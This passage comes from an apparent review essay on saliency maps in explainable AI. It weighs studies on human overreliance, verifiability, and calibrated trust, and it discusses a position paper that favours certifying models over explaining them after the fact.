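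In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) focus on $c$ and $g$. They argue that people decide reasonably whether checking is worth the effort. Participants who solved mazes with a simulated AI relied less on its wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze, or when a correct answer paid more. Crowd workers who earn the same whatever they answer have little reason to study a heatmap, so experiments with them may overstate how much people rely on AI at work.

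The remaining theory is about $s$. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if they let a person verify that the answer is correct. A line through a maze does this because anyone can follow it to the exit, but a red patch on a dog does not show whether the dog is a Gordon setter. If the map gives the archivist only a 5% chance of spotting an error, checking it is worth six seconds. Fok and Weld add that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

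The research on saliency maps fits this last theory best, though not perfectly. The theory explains why maps help people find shortcuts, since a person can see at once that a copyright tag has nothing to do with horses, and why they do not help people distinguish similar species of fox. It does not explain why maps help people learn new categories, which they do by directing attention. The idea that any explanation signals competence also needs qualifying. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people shown a heatmap unrelated to the classifier rejected more labels. In one of the studies that Müller reviewed, well-placed maps made people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. People seem to check whether a map is plausible, but often check nothing else.

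### What explanations should aim for

The best argument for trust as a goal is that people who ignore a model that is usually right would make better decisions if they trusted it more, as the first row of the table above illustrates. But a persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a bad model. Atf and Lewis cite a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations raised trust more for false claims about COVID-19 than for true ones. Atf and Lewis distinguish between "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves. They advise designers to make the system trustworthy, even if trust does not follow immediately.

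Most researchers in this area now aim for appropriate reliance. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, call the evidence on explainability and trust "mixed or inconclusive" and treat trust, distrust and reliance as separate concepts. Appropriate reliance is hard to define, however. Fok and Weld separate outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was the sensible choice at the time. Suppose an archivist labels photographs correctly 72% of the time and a model does so 90% of the time. If she cannot tell which of the model's labels are wrong, she should follow it. She will then over-rely on about one photograph in ten by the outcome standard, but she does nothing wrong by the strategy standard. Some of the overreliance in published experiments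 may be of this harmless kind.

Another position is that saliency maps should be reserved for developers. Müller's review supports this, because the clearest benefits came from finding biases, and professional developers described in interviews how they use maps to form and test hypotheses about a model. But only about four of the 68 studies involved AI experts. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, but not unwilling to do so. The maps helped when the model had learned a shortcut, but not when it had learned from wrong labels. Developers can also stop looking too early once a few maps seem to confirm their first suspicion.

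The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its 49 authors include Haufe, who proposed the statistical association property. They argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Instead, domain experts should test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. People could then rely on a model because of its record, as they would on a well-tested instrument, without understanding how it works.

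They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would be interpretable and would not need a separate explanation. They conclude that any explanation people do need must differ from the model, so it is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown.

The best reply is that a saliency map can provide the answer to one narrow question about one output, such as how far the score for "horse" falls when the source tag is removed, without having to reproduce the model. Anyone with the model can check that answer. Verification also depends on knowing what to test. The classifier that recognised horses by the tag was highly accurate on a standard collection, and experts who only compared its predictions with the correct labels might well have certified it, but the researchers noticed the tag because of saliency maps.

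Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, so the remaining dispute is whether people who only use a model's answers should also see maps. The pooled evidence mostly supports them, since on average explanations added almost nothing beyond the AI's answers. But certification does not fully replace what maps were meant to provide, because a doctor can learn from it how often a model is right, but not whether it is wrong about the scan in front of her.
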